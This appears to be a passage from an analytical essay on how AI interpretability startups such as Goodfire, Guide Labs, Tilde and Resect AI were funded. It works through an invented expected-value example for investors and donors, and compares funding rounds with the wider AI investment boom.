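In an invented example, an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a company whose method has a 20% chance of working. If it works, there is a 50% chance that the company sells for $1 billion, making the stake worth $100 million; otherwise the investor gets nothing. If the method fails, the company might still have a 30% chance of selling for $500 million, a 20% chance of selling for what the investor paid, and a 50% chance of being worthless. The example ignores the shares the company would issue in later rounds.

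| | Chance | Average value of the stake | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 20% | $50 million | $10 million |
| The method fails | 80% | $17 million | $13.6 million |
| Total | | | $23.6 million |

The investment is profitable on average even if the method is certain to fail, because its expected value would be $17 million and it costs $10 million. If new studies halved the chance that the method works, to 10%, the expected value would fall by only 14%, to $20.3 million. An investor with these expectations could therefore still choose to invest after reading every negative study.

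This depends on how much the company is worth without its method. If a company whose method failed had a 5% rather than a 30% chance of a $500 million sale, the stake would be worth $4.5 million on average, and the studies would matter much more. A company can keep its value if it changes methods or if a larger company wants its staff. Goodfire is some evidence of this, because OpenAI's reported interest came after Goodfire had withdrawn customers' access to its autoencoder features. Gompers and colleagues found that, among investors who set a target multiple, late-stage investors wanted 3.2 times their money on average and early-stage investors 7.5 times. OpenAI's reported price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, so the newest investors would have beaten the late-stage target in under a year, but no sale took place.

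A donor concerned with safety has no shares to sell. Suppose again that the method has a 20% chance of working, and that if it works, there is a 25% chance that an AI company uses it to catch a dangerous fault it would otherwise have missed. The grant then has a 5% chance of succeeding, and if the method's chance of working halves, so does the grant's chance of success. Donors therefore have more reason than investors to react to bad results. In 2025 Open Philanthropy set stricter conditions, while Menlo did not mention the studies.

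A profitable company may also do little for safety. Leap Labs, which took donors' money in 2023 to build safety tools for AI laboratories, now sells scientific discovery. Conversely, a company can fail after releasing free tools that safety researchers keep using.

### Guide Labs, Tilde and Resect AI

Guide Labs had no connection to Anthropic and wasn't using its method when it announced a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital. The announcement was dated 17 November 2024, three months after Goodfire had raised $7 million. The Guide Labs team's doctorates came from MIT, the University of Maryland and Mila, a Montreal AI institute. If investors were mainly paying for a connection to Anthropic or for its method, companies with neither should have found it harder to raise money.

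Guide Labs trains models to be interpretable from the start. It argues that when developers train a model only to predict the next word, the model's explanations have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. This argument implies that studying a finished model, as Anthropic did, starts too late. Guide Labs' investors were therefore backing an alternative to dictionary learning.

In February 2026 Guide Labs released a model with 8 billion parameters. According to the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace every token it writes to parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Users can turn those concepts up or down without retraining. The model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and, by the company's own comparison, performs "within range of" models trained on two to seven times as much data. If the comparison holds up, there is less reason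 for Open Philanthropy's doubts about research of this kind, since the 2025 call had asked for much less. But in mid-2026 the company's website still listed only the six firms that had joined its seed round.

Tilde is the closest of the three to Anthropic. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* and the job site Simplify both report an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, and Distill Intelligence adds that researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic took part. Both sources are second-hand and neither gives a date, so the $8 million figure is less certain than the others.

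Tilde also used Anthropic's method. In 2024 its Sieve project applied sparse autoencoders to code generation for the company Benchify, with 99.9% precision according to Simplify. Precision doesn't measure how many cases were missed. Tilde has also released software that it says runs one type of language model up to 70% faster than existing versions. With fewer than ten employees, it can't pursue both interpretability and speed for long.

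Resect AI launched on 3 September 2026 with $25 million, the largest first funding announcement of the three companies. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) described the company as building an "accountability layer" for businesses. GeekWire reported that Resect's software works inside a language model as the model writes, detecting and changing the behaviour that leads to a hallucination. The software also keeps a record for auditors. The company had 30 staff and expected 50 by the end of the year.

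Resect was selling software to catch hallucinations, the problem Goodfire had studied in *Features as Rewards*, but with less public evidence. GeekWire did not report how many hallucinations the software catches, who the company's investors are, or any connection to a leading AI laboratory.

| Company | Announced | Raised | Method | Reported ties to leading AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
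| Guide Labs | November 2024 | $9.3 million | Models built to be interpretable | None |
| Tilde | No date given | $8 million | Sparse autoencoders, later also faster models | Individual researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic invested |
| Resect AI | September 2026 | $25 million | Detecting and changing behaviour inside a model | None |

Among these companies, closer ties did not mean a larger first round. Tilde had the closest ties to Anthropic and raised the least, and Guide Labs raised more than Goodfire had. But the comparison covers only a few companies, and it leaves out startups that failed to raise money, because they would not have announced it. Bernstein and his colleagues designed their experiment partly to avoid this problem.

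The companies' funding diverged later. Goodfire raised $207 million over three rounds, 83% of the total for all four companies, while the other three raised $42.3 million between them. By its later rounds Goodfire had Anthropic as a shareholder, but it also had more published research than the others and several well-known researchers. The funding totals don't show how much each of these advantages mattered.

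### The boom in AI investment

Investors may simply have been funding AI companies of every kind. The four interpretability companies together raised $249 million over about two years, which is 7% of the $3.5 billion that Anthropic alone raised in March 2025. A small spillover of enthusiasm for companies like Anthropic would have been enough to fund all four.

First rounds for interpretability startups grew about threefold, from between $7 million and $9.3 million in 2024 to $25 million for Resect in 2026. Anthropic's rounds grew more than fourfold in about a year, from $750 million to $3.5 billion. Anthropic is not a typical AI company, and Resect is only one startup, but the comparison doesn't suggest that interpretability investment was growing faster than AI investment as a whole. Showing that Anthropic's results attracted extra money would require evidence that interpretability's share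 of AI investment rose after October 2023.

Gompers and colleagues held interviews after their survey, in which some venture capitalists said they looked for hot sectors because they believed their own investors paid them to. Others avoided hot sectors, and most said market cycles had only a modest influence on their decisions.

The boom explains the funding of Guide Labs and Resect fairly well, because that explanation does not depend on a particular method or a famous shareholder. It explains less well why Goodfire received so much more than the others. The boom also makes the quality of the science matter less to investors. In the invented example, suppose that if the method fails, a boom raises the chance of selling the company for $500 million from 30% to 40%. The expected value of the investor's stake then rises by $4 million, the same gain as if the chance that the method works rose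 from 20% to 32%.
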